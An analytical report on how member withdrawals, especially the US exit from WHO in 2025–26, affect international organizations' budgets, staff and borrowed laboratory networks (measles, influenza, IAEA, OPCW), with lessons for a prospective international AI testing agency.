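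It is unclear how far Britain's exit caused the others. Several European governments were cutting their budgets after the 2008 financial crisis and may have reached the same view of UNIDO independently. The order in which they left doesn't show whether they were following Britain.

Chains of withdrawals like this seem to be unusual. UNESCO lost two members in the year after the first American exit, and only Israel left alongside the United States the second time. In the wider data on withdrawals, many group departures have nothing to do with dissatisfaction. For example, four countries left the Central European Free Trade Agreement in 2004 because they were joining the European Union.

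### What the survival figures measure

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2024 study provides the broadest evidence on how departures affect an organization. It covers 532 international organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, meaning they fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed their secretariat. The researchers did not count mergers or replacements as deaths. They estimated whether an organization was more likely to die in the year after a member announced its exit, controlling for factors including the organization's size, region and purpose.

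Departures in general had no clear effect on an organization's survival, and neither did the number of members that left in a year. Only 13 per cent of withdrawals were eventually followed by the organization's death, and only 7 per cent of deaths came after a withdrawal. The study counts departures one year at a time, so its measure of several members leaving is not well suited to cases like UNIDO, where members left over several years, but checks over longer periods gave mostly similar results.

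The results for important members were stronger. After a founding member announced its exit, the estimated risk that the organization would cease to exist was about five times higher (e^1.664 ≈ 5.3), though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about 1.4 to 20 times. The same problems may also have caused both the exits and the organizations' ends. For example, the United States and Brazil, both founders, left the International Tin Council in 1982, and the council ceased to exist in 1990, but new technology and rival producers were already making it impossible to hold up the price of tin.

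Exits by economically powerful members were associated with the organization's survival. The study counts a member as powerful if it is in the top fifth of countries by economic output or is one of the organization's three largest economies. Of the 51 organizations that such a member left, only five eventually died. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, and none of them died.

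The coefficient of −37 implies that the risk of death falls almost exactly to zero. Statistical models usually produce a number like that when a group contains no cases of the outcome, so probably no organization died in the year right after a powerful member announced its exit. Powerful states also choose which organizations to leave, and large, well-established ones such as UNESCO were unlikely to die soon in any case. For both reasons, the result doesn't mean that losing a rich member protects an organization.

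The study also found that an organization was less likely to die if the departing member later returned. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that reform and return may strengthen an organization. But a state can return only to an organization that still exists, so some of this link would appear even if returning made no difference.

The study's two main results lead to opposite predictions for UNESCO, because the United States was both a founder and its richest member. The governments that lend testing institutes to an AI agency would probably also be founders with large economies, so the study gives no clear prediction for them either.

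A bigger problem is that survival is a very low standard. UNESCO met it easily in 2012–13 while cutting 29 per cent of its budget. Heinkelmann-Wild, who studied 115 cases in which the United States withdrew its membership, funding or commitment between 1945 and 2020, gives UNESCO as an example of an institution in decay and in severe financial crisis. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use the first US exit from UNESCO to illustrate how an organization can come out stronger. The two accounts cover different episodes, but an organization can also decay for years without counting as dead. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge this and suggest that future research examine what organizations produce.

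Heinkelmann-Wild's theory is more useful for predicting what an agency would lose. He expects an institution to recover more easily if other powerful states stay and are willing to lead, or if the institution itself has strong capacities and legitimacy. He expects it to do worse if the departing state has something the work requires, such as nuclear weapons for arms control. His statistical results support these expectations.

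If a national testing institute left an AI agency and the agency could not replace it, the agency might stop testing the most important models but keep its secretariat and annual meeting. It would still have survived by the study's definition. A better measure would compare how many advanced models the agency assessed, and how thoroughly, in the two years before the institute left and the two years after.

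## What the United States exit did to the World Health Organization

UNESCO had seven years to adjust between losing American dues in 2011 and losing American membership, but WHO had no such interval. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. The formal notice followed two days later and set the exit for 22 January 2026 (WHO, 2025). By that date, the United States had stopped its voluntary contributions, recalled its staff and left two years' dues unpaid, and the other members had cut WHO's next budget.

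### Why the United States left

*United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), from the American health department, HHS, gives the government's reasons for leaving. Most of them concern COVID-19. HHS argues that WHO declared an emergency too late, praised China despite evidence that it was under-reporting cases, and was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air and from people without symptoms. HHS also argues that WHO made no meaningful reforms afterwards. It says WHO's report on the origins of the virus rejected the possibility that scientists had created it, even though China had withheld genetic sequences and information about laboratories in Wuhan.

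WHO replied that it had acted quickly on the best evidence available and had never recommended lockdowns, mask mandates or vaccine mandates. But some of its supporters accept part of the criticism. Peter Singer, a former adviser to WHO's Director-General, thinks the agency's decisions on the origins and spread of the virus seem to have damaged trust, even where the science could justify them (quoted in Fletcher, 2026, *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*).

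The government also argued that the United States had paid a disproportionate share of the WHO's costs for decades. HHS puts recent American payments at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. This is a weak reason for leaving, because the voluntary contributions were 84 per cent of the total and the government could have stopped all of them while keeping its vote.

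None of these complaints came with a demand that WHO's members could meet by passing a resolution, as the Universal Postal Union's members did in 2019. In a joint statement (published by HHS) on the day of the exit, the secretaries of state and health called WHO "beyond repair". The US government seems to have wanted to leave more than to bargain. By that day it had signed about 15 health agreements directly with other countries, mostly in Africa, which Fletcher estimates are worth $16 billion. Such agreements give Washington the control a donor gets from earmarking, without going through an agency.

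### What stopped, and when

The one-year notice applied only to membership. It did nothing to slow the loss of money and people.

| What WHO lost | Size | When it stopped | Effect of the notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | $490 million expected for 2024–25 | During 2025 | None |
| Lent staff | Hundreds of specialists | During 2025 | None |
| Assessed dues | $130 million a year | Unpaid from 2024 onwards | The debt grew, but no money arrived |
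| Membership | One vote in the Assembly | 22 January 2026, according to Washington | Put the exit off for a year |

Exactly how much voluntary money WHO lost is unclear. The United States gave $1.284 billion in dues and gifts for 2022–23, but Health Policy Watch reports that WHO expected only $750.9 million from it for 2024–25, including $490.3 million in gifts that the Biden administration had committed. That is about $245 million a year in gifts, less than half of the average HHS quotes. The lower figure is probably closer to what WHO was counting on when the notice arrived. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* puts American gifts over the previous decade at between $102 million and $402 million a year. WHO did not answer when Health Policy Watch asked what had happened to the $490.3 million, so some of it may have arrived before the cut-off.

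Fortune (2026) reported that the United States had also supplied WHO with hundreds of public health specialists. Some worked daily with WHO employees in Geneva and the regional offices. In 2025 the government recalled all of them, along with its contractors, and withdrew its experts from WHO's committees and technical working groups. WHO's figures for staff cuts probably exclude them, since they worked for the American government. Testers on loan to an AI agency could leave just as abruptly unless the loan agreements had their own notice periods.

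The dues were different because the United States still owed them. The Biden administration left office without paying the $130.3 million due for 2024, so its successor could immediately withhold a full year's dues. It then withheld the same amount for 2025. In January 2026 the State Department said the United States would pay nothing before withdrawing, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The two years' dues total $260.6 million, but CIDRAP puts the debt at $278 million, and later reports put it at about $280 million. It is unclear what makes up the difference.

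American non-payment accounts for most of the shortfall in WHO's dues. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that WHO had collected about 70 per cent of its 2025 dues by May 2026, leaving more than $184 million unpaid. The United States owed about $130 million of that. Without that debt, the collection rate would have been close to 88 per cent.

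### A smaller budget

WHO budgets for two years at a time, and the World Health Assembly was due to adopt the 2026–27 budget in May 2025, four months after the American notice. Members could therefore plan for the loss before the new budget began, but the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 left a shortfall in a budget that WHO was already spending.

In May 2025 the Assembly approved $4.2 billion for base programmes, which exclude polio eradication and emergency appeals. This was about 15 per cent less than the 2024–25 base budget, which WHO gives as $4,968 million. The secretariat had first proposed $5.3 billion, then reduced this to about $4.9 billion by early 2025. The cut is usually given as 21 per cent, which is measured against the first proposal, although that proposal would have raised spending. Some news reports make the cut look far larger by comparing the $4.2 billion with the previous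 total of $6.8 billion, which includes polio and emergencies.

The American exit can't explain the whole reduction. The secretariat cut $1.1 billion from its plan, but it had expected only $751 million from the United States for 2024–25, and some of that would have gone to polio and emergencies. Other governments were cutting foreign aid at the same time. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) describes a global financial crisis that the American withdrawal made worse, which seems about right.

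Even the smaller budget was far from fully funded when the Assembly met in May 2025. WHO had secured about $2.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch, leaving a gap of roughly $1.7 billion. By February 2026 it had secured 85 per cent of the budget, and by May the gap was $420 million, or 10 per cent. Against the original $5.3 billion plan, WHO had been about $2.7 billion short in May 2025. A year later it had closed some $2.3 billion of that gap, about half by raising money and half by cutting its planned spending.

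Other estimates of the gap are higher. In May 2026, Diplomatic Courier put it at nearly $1.9 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the figure delegates heard at the Assembly that month and may be an older number. The European Union's figure of 15 per cent seems to cover the whole programme, including emergency operations, which were short of another $553 million. Adding that to the base gap gives $973 million, or about 16 per cent of a total budget of roughly $6.2 billion.

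### Which work shrank

WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025 and expected to lose 2,371 of them, or about a quarter, by June 2026. These numbers come from an internal document that Reuters obtained, as reported by Taiwan's Liberty Times (2026). Headquarters shrank from 76 departments to 34 and from 14 senior managers to 7.

By 13 March 2026, 2,507 people had left WHO, but it had abolished only 1,232 posts. About half of the departures therefore happened in other ways, including resignation. An agency cannot choose which skills it keeps when people resign, and the specialists who can most easily find other work may leave first. Botswana, speaking for 47 African members, asked WHO to protect its technical expertise and institutional memory. Assistant Director-General Raul Thomas told members that they could not expect the same results from a smaller workforce.

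The division of the cuts between offices suggests that members tried to give some protection to the countries that rely most on WHO's help. The base budget for the African region fell by 14 per cent, from $1,326 million to $1,139 million, but its share of the total rose from 25 to 27 per cent. The regional office says that other major offices had similar cuts, and if so, headquarters must have lost well over 21 per cent. WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results also describes an effort to protect core functions and the work that countries had ranked highest, though this is the agency's own account.

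The remaining shortages look more like the result of earmarks. In February 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, warned the Executive Board of "pockets of poverty" in emergency preparedness, antimicrobial resistance and climate resilience, and said the rest of the money would be hard to raise (UN News (2026)). A large share of the budget is still earmarked, according to Global Issues' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026). If WHO had been free to move all its money, it could have handled a 15 per cent shortfall by cutting where members thought it would do the least harm, and few of them would have picked emergency preparedness so soon after COVID-19.

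American gifts had also been earmarked, for work including emergency response, polio eradication, and maternal and child health, according to KFF. So when the United States left, the losses fell on the subjects it had chosen to fund, which were not necessarily the ones the world could most easily do without. To separate the two effects properly, an assessor would have to add the lost American gifts to a table of approved and received money for 2026–27.

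Emergencies are the most worrying case. WHO keeps a contingency fund to pay for the first days of its response to an outbreak. The fund is supposed to hold $100 million, but by May 2026 it held less than $20 million. An independent committee that oversees WHO's emergency work warned that the agency risked repeating what happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when it cut emergency teams that it later needed. An Ebola outbreak had already begun, and by September Tedros was calling the epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo the fastest-growing in history. WHO had less money in hand to respond to the outbreak, but blaming the cuts for the outbreak itself would require evidence on how it started and spread.

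WHO's report of health gains in 2025 does not show that the cuts were harmless. One success it cites, higher coverage of the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, came before the cuts, with coverage rising from 17 per cent in 2019 to 31 per cent in 2024. The report also lists slower programmes and less technical support among the immediate consequences of having less money, and these could take several years to affect people's health.

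On 2 September 2026 Tedros told journalists that WHO was not in crisis and would not face a second wave of budget cuts (RIA Novosti, 2026). He said the agency had balanced its budget after the American exit and revised its structure. His account is believable for the base budget, given how far the gap had narrowed. But matching planned spending to expected income does not restore the posts WHO had abolished or refill the contingency fund. Tedros said he would use his last year in office, which ends in August 2027, to persuade members to raise their dues.

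### Who filled the gap

Under its "78% model", WHO left the American share of the dues out of its budget rather than ask the remaining members to cover it. Those members did accept a 20 per cent rise in dues, which they had agreed in principle in 2022, long before the US gave notice of withdrawal. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* puts the extra income at $90 million a year. That replaces almost 70 per cent of the American dues, though members had originally meant the money to pay for growth.

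Tedros told the Board that WHO would have been in a "far worse situation" without the rise in dues. The rise has also made the budget a little more flexible. If the other members pay in full, their dues will come to about $1.07 billion in 2026–27, or 26 per cent of base funding. In 2024–25, dues would have covered 23 per cent if every member had paid, but only about 18 per cent without the United States' share.

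More than half of the extra $90 million comes from China. WHO's draft assessments show how.

| China's annual dues | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $87.6 million |
| 2026, with the new UN scale only | $114.9 million |
| 2026, with the new scale and the 20 per cent rise | $137.8 million |

China's bill rises by $50.2 million a year. Of this, $27.3 million comes from the new scale, which reflects China's larger share of world income and would have applied whether or not the United States left. The rest comes from the general 20 per cent rise, which China was one of only two states to oppose at the Board's February 2025 meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. Some countries' bills fall despite the general rise, including Brazil's, which drops from $11.6 million to $9.7 million.

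Three months later, Vice-Premier Liu Guozhong told the Assembly that China would give WHO an additional $500 million over five years. China's mission in Geneva explained that the sum included higher dues, voluntary contributions, and projects paid for through a Chinese development fund, but it published no breakdown. If China's dues stay at the 2026 level for five years, the increase over 2025 will total about $251 million, so about half of what many people took for a large new gift would be money that China owes anyway. Further rises in dues would make that share larger.

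The other half is hard to find. WHO's May 2025 list of pledges gave amounts for Switzerland, Sweden and Qatar but marked China's as still to be confirmed. In October 2026 the Liberty Times could find no public record of how much of the $500 million China had paid. WHO's accounts aren't set up to track a pledge made up of three kinds of money, so the missing record doesn't show that China has failed to pay. But The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China's voluntary donations remained low in 2025. Even if all $500 million were new, it would average $100 million a year, compared with the $375 million a year that WHO had expected from the United States in 2024–25.

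Other members replaced most of the dues WHO lost, but new gifts replaced much less of the voluntary money. A pledging event in May 2025 raised an additional $210 million for 2025 to 2028, including $80 million from Switzerland and $57 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity. Spread over four years, this is about $53 million a year, or roughly a fifth of the American gifts WHO had expected.

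These changes leave WHO's dues slightly more concentrated than before. With the United States no longer counted, China pays about 26 per cent of the total, more than the United States ever did under the 22 per cent limit. China has also nominated the health official Song Li to succeed Tedros, which is an ordinary use of membership. There is no sign so far that China has attached conditions to its dues, but a future threat to withhold them would be at least as serious for WHO's core funding as the American one was.

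### Whether the United States has left

The United States regards its withdrawal as complete, but WHO's members have not accepted it. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. Its drafters left one out on purpose in the 1940s because they wanted every country to take part in fighting disease. The United States joined in 1948 under a resolution of Congress that reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country met in full its financial obligations for the organization's current fiscal year. The World Health Assembly accepted American membership on those terms.

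The secretariat reads that proviso as making payment a condition of leaving, so in its view the United States remains a member until it pays. According to Firstpost, an HHS official told reporters that the law did not require payment before departure. On that view the dues are at most an ordinary debt, which the United States could still owe after leaving. The wording favours WHO, since "provided" normally introduces a condition. But WHO's claim to two years' dues is weaker, because the resolution mentions only the current fiscal year, and a narrow reading might let the United States leave after paying for that year alone.

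WHO members have mostly avoided discussing the American exit. The Executive Board took no position on it at its February 2026 meeting. Israel was the only one of the Board's 34 members to speak on the subject, and it argued that there was nothing left to discuss (Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026)). China, which did not have a seat on the Board, objected to the silence and said that member states could not come and go as they pleased.

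In May 2026 a committee approved, without debate, the suspension of the American vote from 2027. This was a routine penalty for members in arrears, and nine developing countries faced it too. But an organization can suspend the vote only of a state it still counts as a member, which is why Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that the decision was "consequential". In July 2026 WHO's website still described the American notification of withdrawal as pending.

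The debt could matter more than the lost vote, since the United States has already stopped attending meetings. If WHO keeps assessing the United States at 22 per cent, the debt will grow by about $152 million a year and exceed $580 million by the end of 2027. That is close to the $612 million the United States owed UNESCO when it left in 2018. No one can force Washington to pay, but a future administration that wanted to rejoin would have to deal with the debt.

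WHO has been flexible about such bills before. The Soviet Union and six of its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving. WHO refused to accept the withdrawals and listed them as inactive members. By 1956 all seven had come back, after paying a fraction of what they owed and without applying to rejoin. Treating the United States the same way would let a later president bring the country back quickly. It would also spare members a vote on whether the exit was lawful, which may be why so few want to discuss that question.

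Argentina's case is legally simpler, because it joined without reserving a right to leave. It announced its withdrawal in February 2025, shortly after the United States did. The Director-General advised members that the notice should not take effect unless the Assembly departed from its past practice. The Board nevertheless adopted without objection a draft by Argentina and Israel that recommended accepting the withdrawal.

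When the Assembly considered Argentina's exit in May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognizing it, while Germany and others wanted to leave the question open. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* describes the compromise they reached. Members took note of Argentina's message, said that WHO would always welcome its full cooperation, and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable". This lets Argentina say it has left without requiring WHO to agree. Little money is at stake, since Argentina's dues for 2026 were to be $3.4 million, or about half a per cent of the total. The precedent matters more, because if members had recognized the exit, any other state could have cited it as proof that WHO's constitution lets a member leave, with or without a debt.

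### The pandemic agreement

The Assembly adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics on 20 May 2025, with the United States absent. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the absence made agreement easier. This is plausible because the Assembly adopted the text by consensus, so a single determined objector could have held it up, and Washington had just attacked WHO's whole approach to pandemics.

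Whether the exit helped the agreement pass depends on what it is compared with. A Trump administration that had stayed in WHO and kept its seat at the talks might well have blocked the text, so the exit probably helped compared with that. It is much less clear that it helped compared with American membership as it had been until January 2025, because the Biden administration had supported the negotiations. The agreement also had momentum as a response to COVID-19, which is how WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) presents it. Some governments may also have been keener to finish it because the exit had made WHO look weak.

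Later events count against giving the exit much credit. Members had postponed one of the hardest subjects, a system for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits, such as vaccines. They then had a year to negotiate it without the United States, yet in May 2026 Diplomatic Courier described the agreement as stalled. The remaining members evidently had serious disagreements of their own. A better test of the exit's effect would be whether the provisions American negotiators had resisted grew stronger between the late 2024 drafts and the final text.

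## When governments lend an agency its laboratories

After the United States left WHO, other members could replace most of its dues because money from any government can be used the same way. Laboratories are harder to replace because they bring trained people, tested methods and materials that may exist in only a few places. An agency that loses a laboratory can have the money for a new one and still go without the lost laboratory's work for years. The harm depends on how many other laboratories can do the same work and how much of it the agency can do itself.

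### Why money alone does not replace a laboratory

Suppose a government gives an agency $5 million a year and also lends it a laboratory that costs $5 million a year to run. If the government leaves, another donor could replace the cash with a bank transfer. To replace the laboratory, the agency has to find specialists, equip a building and obtain reference materials, which are samples with known contents that a laboratory uses to check its results. The new laboratory then has to show, over many tests, that it gets the right answers. Extra money can shorten some of these steps but not all, because staff have to learn a method before they can show that they use it reliably.

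Any laboratory can buy the basic measles test, which detects antibodies that the body makes soon after infection. But a national laboratory in the network that WHO coordinates must also pass regular tests on samples supplied by a laboratory in Melbourne. Each year the national laboratory also sends at least 50 of its own samples, or a tenth of them, to a more experienced laboratory, and the two sets of results must agree at least 90 per cent of the time. A new laboratory with the same kit would have no such record, so a health ministry deciding whether to vaccinate a whole district would have less reason to trust its results.

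A laboratory can also lose funding while keeping its capability, or the reverse. It may keep its staff but run out of kits, or have plenty of kits after its best people have resigned. Both have happened within the measles network since 2025.

### The measles network and its missing $8 million

WHO built the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network from the late 1990s, modeled on an older polio network. It grew from 88 laboratories in 2001 to almost 700 in 2012. National laboratories test samples from patients with a fever and a rash. Regional reference laboratories check the national laboratories' work and identify virus strains to trace where an outbreak came from. Three global specialized laboratories above them develop methods and train the rest. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs one, and British and Japanese public health institutes run the other two.

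The regional laboratory in Entebbe, Uganda, supports eight other countries that can't do all of this work themselves, according to the WHO Foundation's *What Does it Take to Track and Tame Measles Outbreaks?* It provides training, quality checks and strain identification. In 2024 the whole network tested more than 500,000 samples, 27 per cent more than the year before, as PAHO's *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge* reported. (PAHO is the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's office for the Americas.)

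Swissinfo's *WHO’s global lab network faces collapse without new funding* reports that the network's central budget was about $8 million a year, all of it from the United States. That is about $16 a sample, or $10,500 for each of 760 laboratories, which is far too little to run a laboratory, so governments were paying most of the cost themselves. In Michigan Public's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'* (2025), a WHO spokesperson said that some laboratories in rich countries provide their own staff and infrastructure.

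The laboratory network's central budget of $8 million was about 0.24 per cent of WHO's 2023 revenue of $3.3 billion. Leaving the network out would hardly change a measure of dependence across WHO's whole budget, even though a single payer funded the network's entire central budget.

The United States stopped paying after President Trump ordered it to leave WHO in January 2025. CSIS's *A Quarter-Century of Disease Prevention Efforts at Risk* and a CDC spokesperson both attributed the cut to that order. The spokesperson added that the United States was not supporting measles laboratories in other countries. By March, WHO's Director-General was warning of an "imminent shutdown". The year's notice for withdrawal did not protect the funding because it was voluntary.

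In May 2025 the WHO Foundation (2025), a charity that raises money for WHO, launched an emergency appeal for $3.6 million. The money was meant to keep the network functioning and support the measles response, including 20 priority laboratories, in 22 high-risk African countries. ELMA, a private foundation, offered to match up to $2 million in donations received by the end of July.

The appeal raised $2 million in 2025, according to the WHO Foundation's *We support the Global Measles & Rubella Laboratory Network*. That was 56 per cent of the target and a quarter of what the United States had paid each year. ELMA gave half of the money. Other donors, including the Skoll Foundation, gave the rest, which was enough to claim only half of the match on offer. The WHO Foundation credits the appeal with keeping testing, specimen transport and emergency coordination going without interruption.

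The appeal also put the yearly need at $22 million, almost three times the figure WHO officials had given in March, though the two figures cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $8 million a year | The network's central costs, which the United States paid |
| $5 million a year | WHO's measles specialists in Geneva, regional offices and affected countries, whom the United States also paid for |
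| $22 million a year | The network and WHO's global measles and rubella programme together |
| $3.6 million | The target of the 2025 emergency appeal |
| $2 million | What the appeal raised |

American support for the network and the specialists came to $13 million, leaving $9 million of the $22 million. Other donors may have paid the rest, or it may have been for work that WHO wanted to do but couldn't afford. The WHO Foundation's later page gives the $22 million as the budget for the network alone, which is probably a simplification, since the original appeal explicitly included the wider programme. None of these figures includes what governments spend on their own laboratories.

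The WHO Foundation calls the CDC one of the network's largest funders, but news reports call it the only one. The descriptions differ because the CDC paid all of the central budget, while Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan supplied technical help and each participating country contributed its own laboratory.

### What condition the network is in

The network was still operating in 2026. Its coordinators published new guidance on how laboratories should handle outbreaks in November 2025 (Mulders, 2025, *Chapter 13. Global Measles Rubella Laboratory Network (GMRLN)*). By April 2026 it had more than 770 laboratories, according to *Disease Prevention Relies on a Strong Surveillance System* (Vetter, 2026). Vetter, who works for the WHO Foundation, was still appealing for support. Neither account names a donor that has replaced the $8 million.

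The number of laboratories is a poor measure of the network's health, because governments own the laboratories, which remain members even when they have nothing to test with. In August 2025 scientists at the Entebbe laboratory described shortages of staff, reagents, kits and equipment across the network. Many African governments would struggle to make up for such shortages. *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks* describes an unpublished survey of 30 African countries, half of which could not have kept laboratory services running for more than three months without outside support. The survey covered laboratories in general, so measles laboratories may be doing better or worse.

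A more useful measure would be how quickly the laboratories report. WHO's target is at least 80 per cent of results within four days of receiving a sample. A fall in that share after 2024, especially in countries that had relied on American money, would be good evidence that the cut had done damage.

Measles deaths are a poor substitute measure because vaccination explains most of their decline. An estimated 72,000 people died of measles in 2025, down 91 per cent since 2000, according to WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026). Samantaroy (2026) reported in *Global Measles Vaccine Coverage Remains Fragile* that nearly 10 million people still caught the disease in 2025. Several countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have since lost their measles-free status. If laboratories confirm outbreaks more slowly, the effect may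 show up in case numbers only later.

The network also depends on American skills, which $2 million in donations could not replace. *Measles and rubella*, a review of testing methods, credits the CDC with starting the programme that checks whether laboratories can detect and sequence the virus's genetic material. The CDC and WHO also jointly train African laboratories, according to *The African measles and rubella laboratory network*. In the CDC's undated video *Accelerating Measles and Rubella Testing in 120 Countries*, the agency's scientists describe sending test reagents to about 120 countries. In March 2025, the spokesperson implied that foreign laboratories would no longer get such help, but also said that the CDC was still providing "essential laboratory supplies", without saying to whom.

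American capability has also been shrinking at home. In April 2026 the CDC posted measles virus genetic data that it had held for months while a team depleted by layoffs and resignations worked through it, according to KFF Health News' *CDC Puts Rabies And Pox Virus Testing On Hold As Staff Dwindles*. An agency that borrows from a national laboratory is therefore exposed to that country's domestic budget cuts, even if the government there has no dispute with the agency.

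If the CDC stopped contributing altogether, the British and Japanese laboratories could take over some of its training and reference work. The Melbourne laboratory already supplies the samples for the antibody tests, and WHO publishes the network's methods in a shared manual. The network would lose capacity, but staff at the remaining laboratories would still know how to test for measles.

### The influenza centres

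WHO's influenza network is older, dating from 1952, and relies more heavily on a few laboratories. WHO has no influenza laboratory of its own. About 150 national influenza centres collect viruses from patients and send a selection to five main collaborating centres, in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. Other centres specialize in animal influenza.

The collaborating centres compare new viruses with the strains in existing vaccines. They infect ferrets with a known strain, collect the antibodies and test how well these recognize the new virus. If the antibodies recognize it poorly, the vaccine may need to change. The centres' directors meet twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere's vaccine and in September for the southern one, and WHO publishes their recommendations for manufacturers.

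Host governments pay for most of this. Under a 2011 agreement, vaccine makers and other companies that use the network also contribute about $28 million a year to WHO's pandemic influenza work, and some of that money goes to laboratories in poorer countries. These companies have a strong reason to pay because they need the viruses and recommendations to make their products. The measles network had no comparable source of income when the American money stopped.

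The CDC laboratory in Atlanta is one of the five main centres in WHO's flu network, so the American withdrawal put a large part of the system in doubt. In late January 2025 the CDC told its staff to stop communicating with WHO, but about a month later its scientists joined by video the meeting on the next flu vaccine for the northern hemisphere. The United States needs the same information as other countries, because its regulator chooses the strains for American vaccines each spring.

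It is less clear how much of this cooperation has continued since January 2026, when the US government considers its membership to have ended. WHO designates a collaborating centre for up to four years at a time, but the designation doesn't compel a laboratory to share anything, so a laboratory might stay on WHO's list after it had stopped sending anything useful. An assessor could check separately whether the Atlanta centre still takes part in the twice-yearly meetings, receives viruses from abroad, and supplies vaccine candidates and reagents to other countries, since these activities could end at different times.

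If the Atlanta centre left, the other four could divide its samples among them, but they would have more viruses to handle, and health ministries in the Americas would have to ship theirs further. Setting up a new centre would take much longer. The Beijing laboratory had shared influenza viruses with WHO for decades before it became the fifth centre in 2010.

### The IAEA's own laboratory and its partners

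The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, so it does not rely entirely on the about two dozen that member states provide. The laboratories analyze samples of nuclear material and the cotton cloths that inspectors use to wipe surfaces inside nuclear plants. A uranium particle too small to see can show whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level it declared.

Seibersdorf analyses most of the nuclear material samples itself. It screens the cloths, analyses some and sends others to outside laboratories under code numbers, so the scientists testing them do not know which country they came from. The agency can send parts of one sample to several laboratories and compare the answers. A government that wanted to protect an ally would have to know which sample to tamper with, and a false result might still stand out.

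Members' dues pay for the regular work at Seibersdorf, while governments pay for much of the outside capacity, partly through their national support programmes. These programmes also lend experts, develop inspection equipment and train staff. The United States has for decades trained IAEA inspectors at Los Alamos, where they can practise measuring real plutonium and highly enriched uranium. If this training ended, the agency could not buy an equivalent course at short notice, because very few places can offer one.

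The IAEA can send an outside laboratory's share of routine samples to other laboratories if they have room. To add a new laboratory, the agency has to check its methods and compare its results on test samples. For the most delicate particle analysis, this can take several years.

In the early 2010s the IAEA rebuilt and extended its Seibersdorf laboratories, partly so that its findings would depend less on outside laboratories. The main additions included a large instrument for analysing individual uranium particles. The project cost about €80 million and took roughly five years. Members' voluntary contributions paid for part of it, so the IAEA reduced its dependence on borrowed laboratories partly with earmarked money.

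Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, judged that voluntary money and lent experts filled gaps at the IAEA but distorted its planning and priorities. He recommended paying for all core activities from the regular budget, but he thought that decades of nearly flat budgets had seriously affected the agency's infrastructure and its ability to adopt modern technical tools. Without more regular funding, the agency would probably have done less work if it had refused such help.

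### The chemical weapons laboratories

The OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, has the strictest rules on borrowing laboratories. It relies on more than 20 designated laboratories to analyse samples from suspected attacks, and member states own and mostly pay for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two of these laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, so the organization can't depend on one laboratory's answer.

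To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory must identify the chemicals in samples the OPCW sends it. The OPCW grades the results, and over three consecutive tests the laboratory needs the top grade at least twice and nothing below the second-best grade. An outside body must also accredit its quality controls. A designated laboratory must keep taking the tests, and the OPCW suspends those that fall short.

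Under these rules, replacing a laboratory would take at least one or two years, depending on the samples it tests. The OPCW tests laboratories on environmental samples, such as soil, twice a year, so three tests in a row span at least 12 months. It tests them on blood and urine samples once a year, so qualifying for that work takes at least two years. Both estimates assume that the new laboratory already has the staff and equipment and passes every test. The organization can accept this delay because other designated laboratories can do the work in the meantime.

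The OPCW's own laboratory, near The Hague, prepares the tests, divides real samples and sends them out. It can also analyse samples itself, but the convention requires the formal result to come from the designated laboratories.

Borrowing government laboratories has served the OPCW well in some of its hardest cases. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, UN inspectors left Syria with their samples on 31 August. The United Nations published its report on 16 September, based partly on analyses by OPCW-designated laboratories. An agency of the OPCW's size could not keep enough specialists waiting for an attack that might not come for years, but governments already employ them to protect their own armed forces and civilians.

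The system's checks proved useful again in 2018, after someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England. Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical agent, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW was able to reply that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample to check the laboratories' work.

### Which features kept the work going

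| | Measles | Influenza | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | More than 770 laboratories, but one central funder until 2025 | Five main centres | About two dozen outside laboratories | More than 20 designated laboratories |
| Who pays | Governments for their own laboratories; the United States, then emergency donors, for central costs | Mostly host governments, with some industry money | Dues for its own laboratory; governments for much of the outside work | Mostly host governments |
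| What the agency can do alone | Coordinate and accredit | Coordinate and publish advice | Analyse most nuclear material samples and some cloths | Prepare, divide and analyse samples, but not produce the formal result |
| How it replaces a laboratory | Moves work to another reference laboratory | Divides work among the other centres | Moves samples, or approves a new laboratory | Uses another designated laboratory, or tests a new one |
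| Time to add a new one | Depends on training and accreditation | Probably many years for a main centre | Up to several years | At least one to two years |

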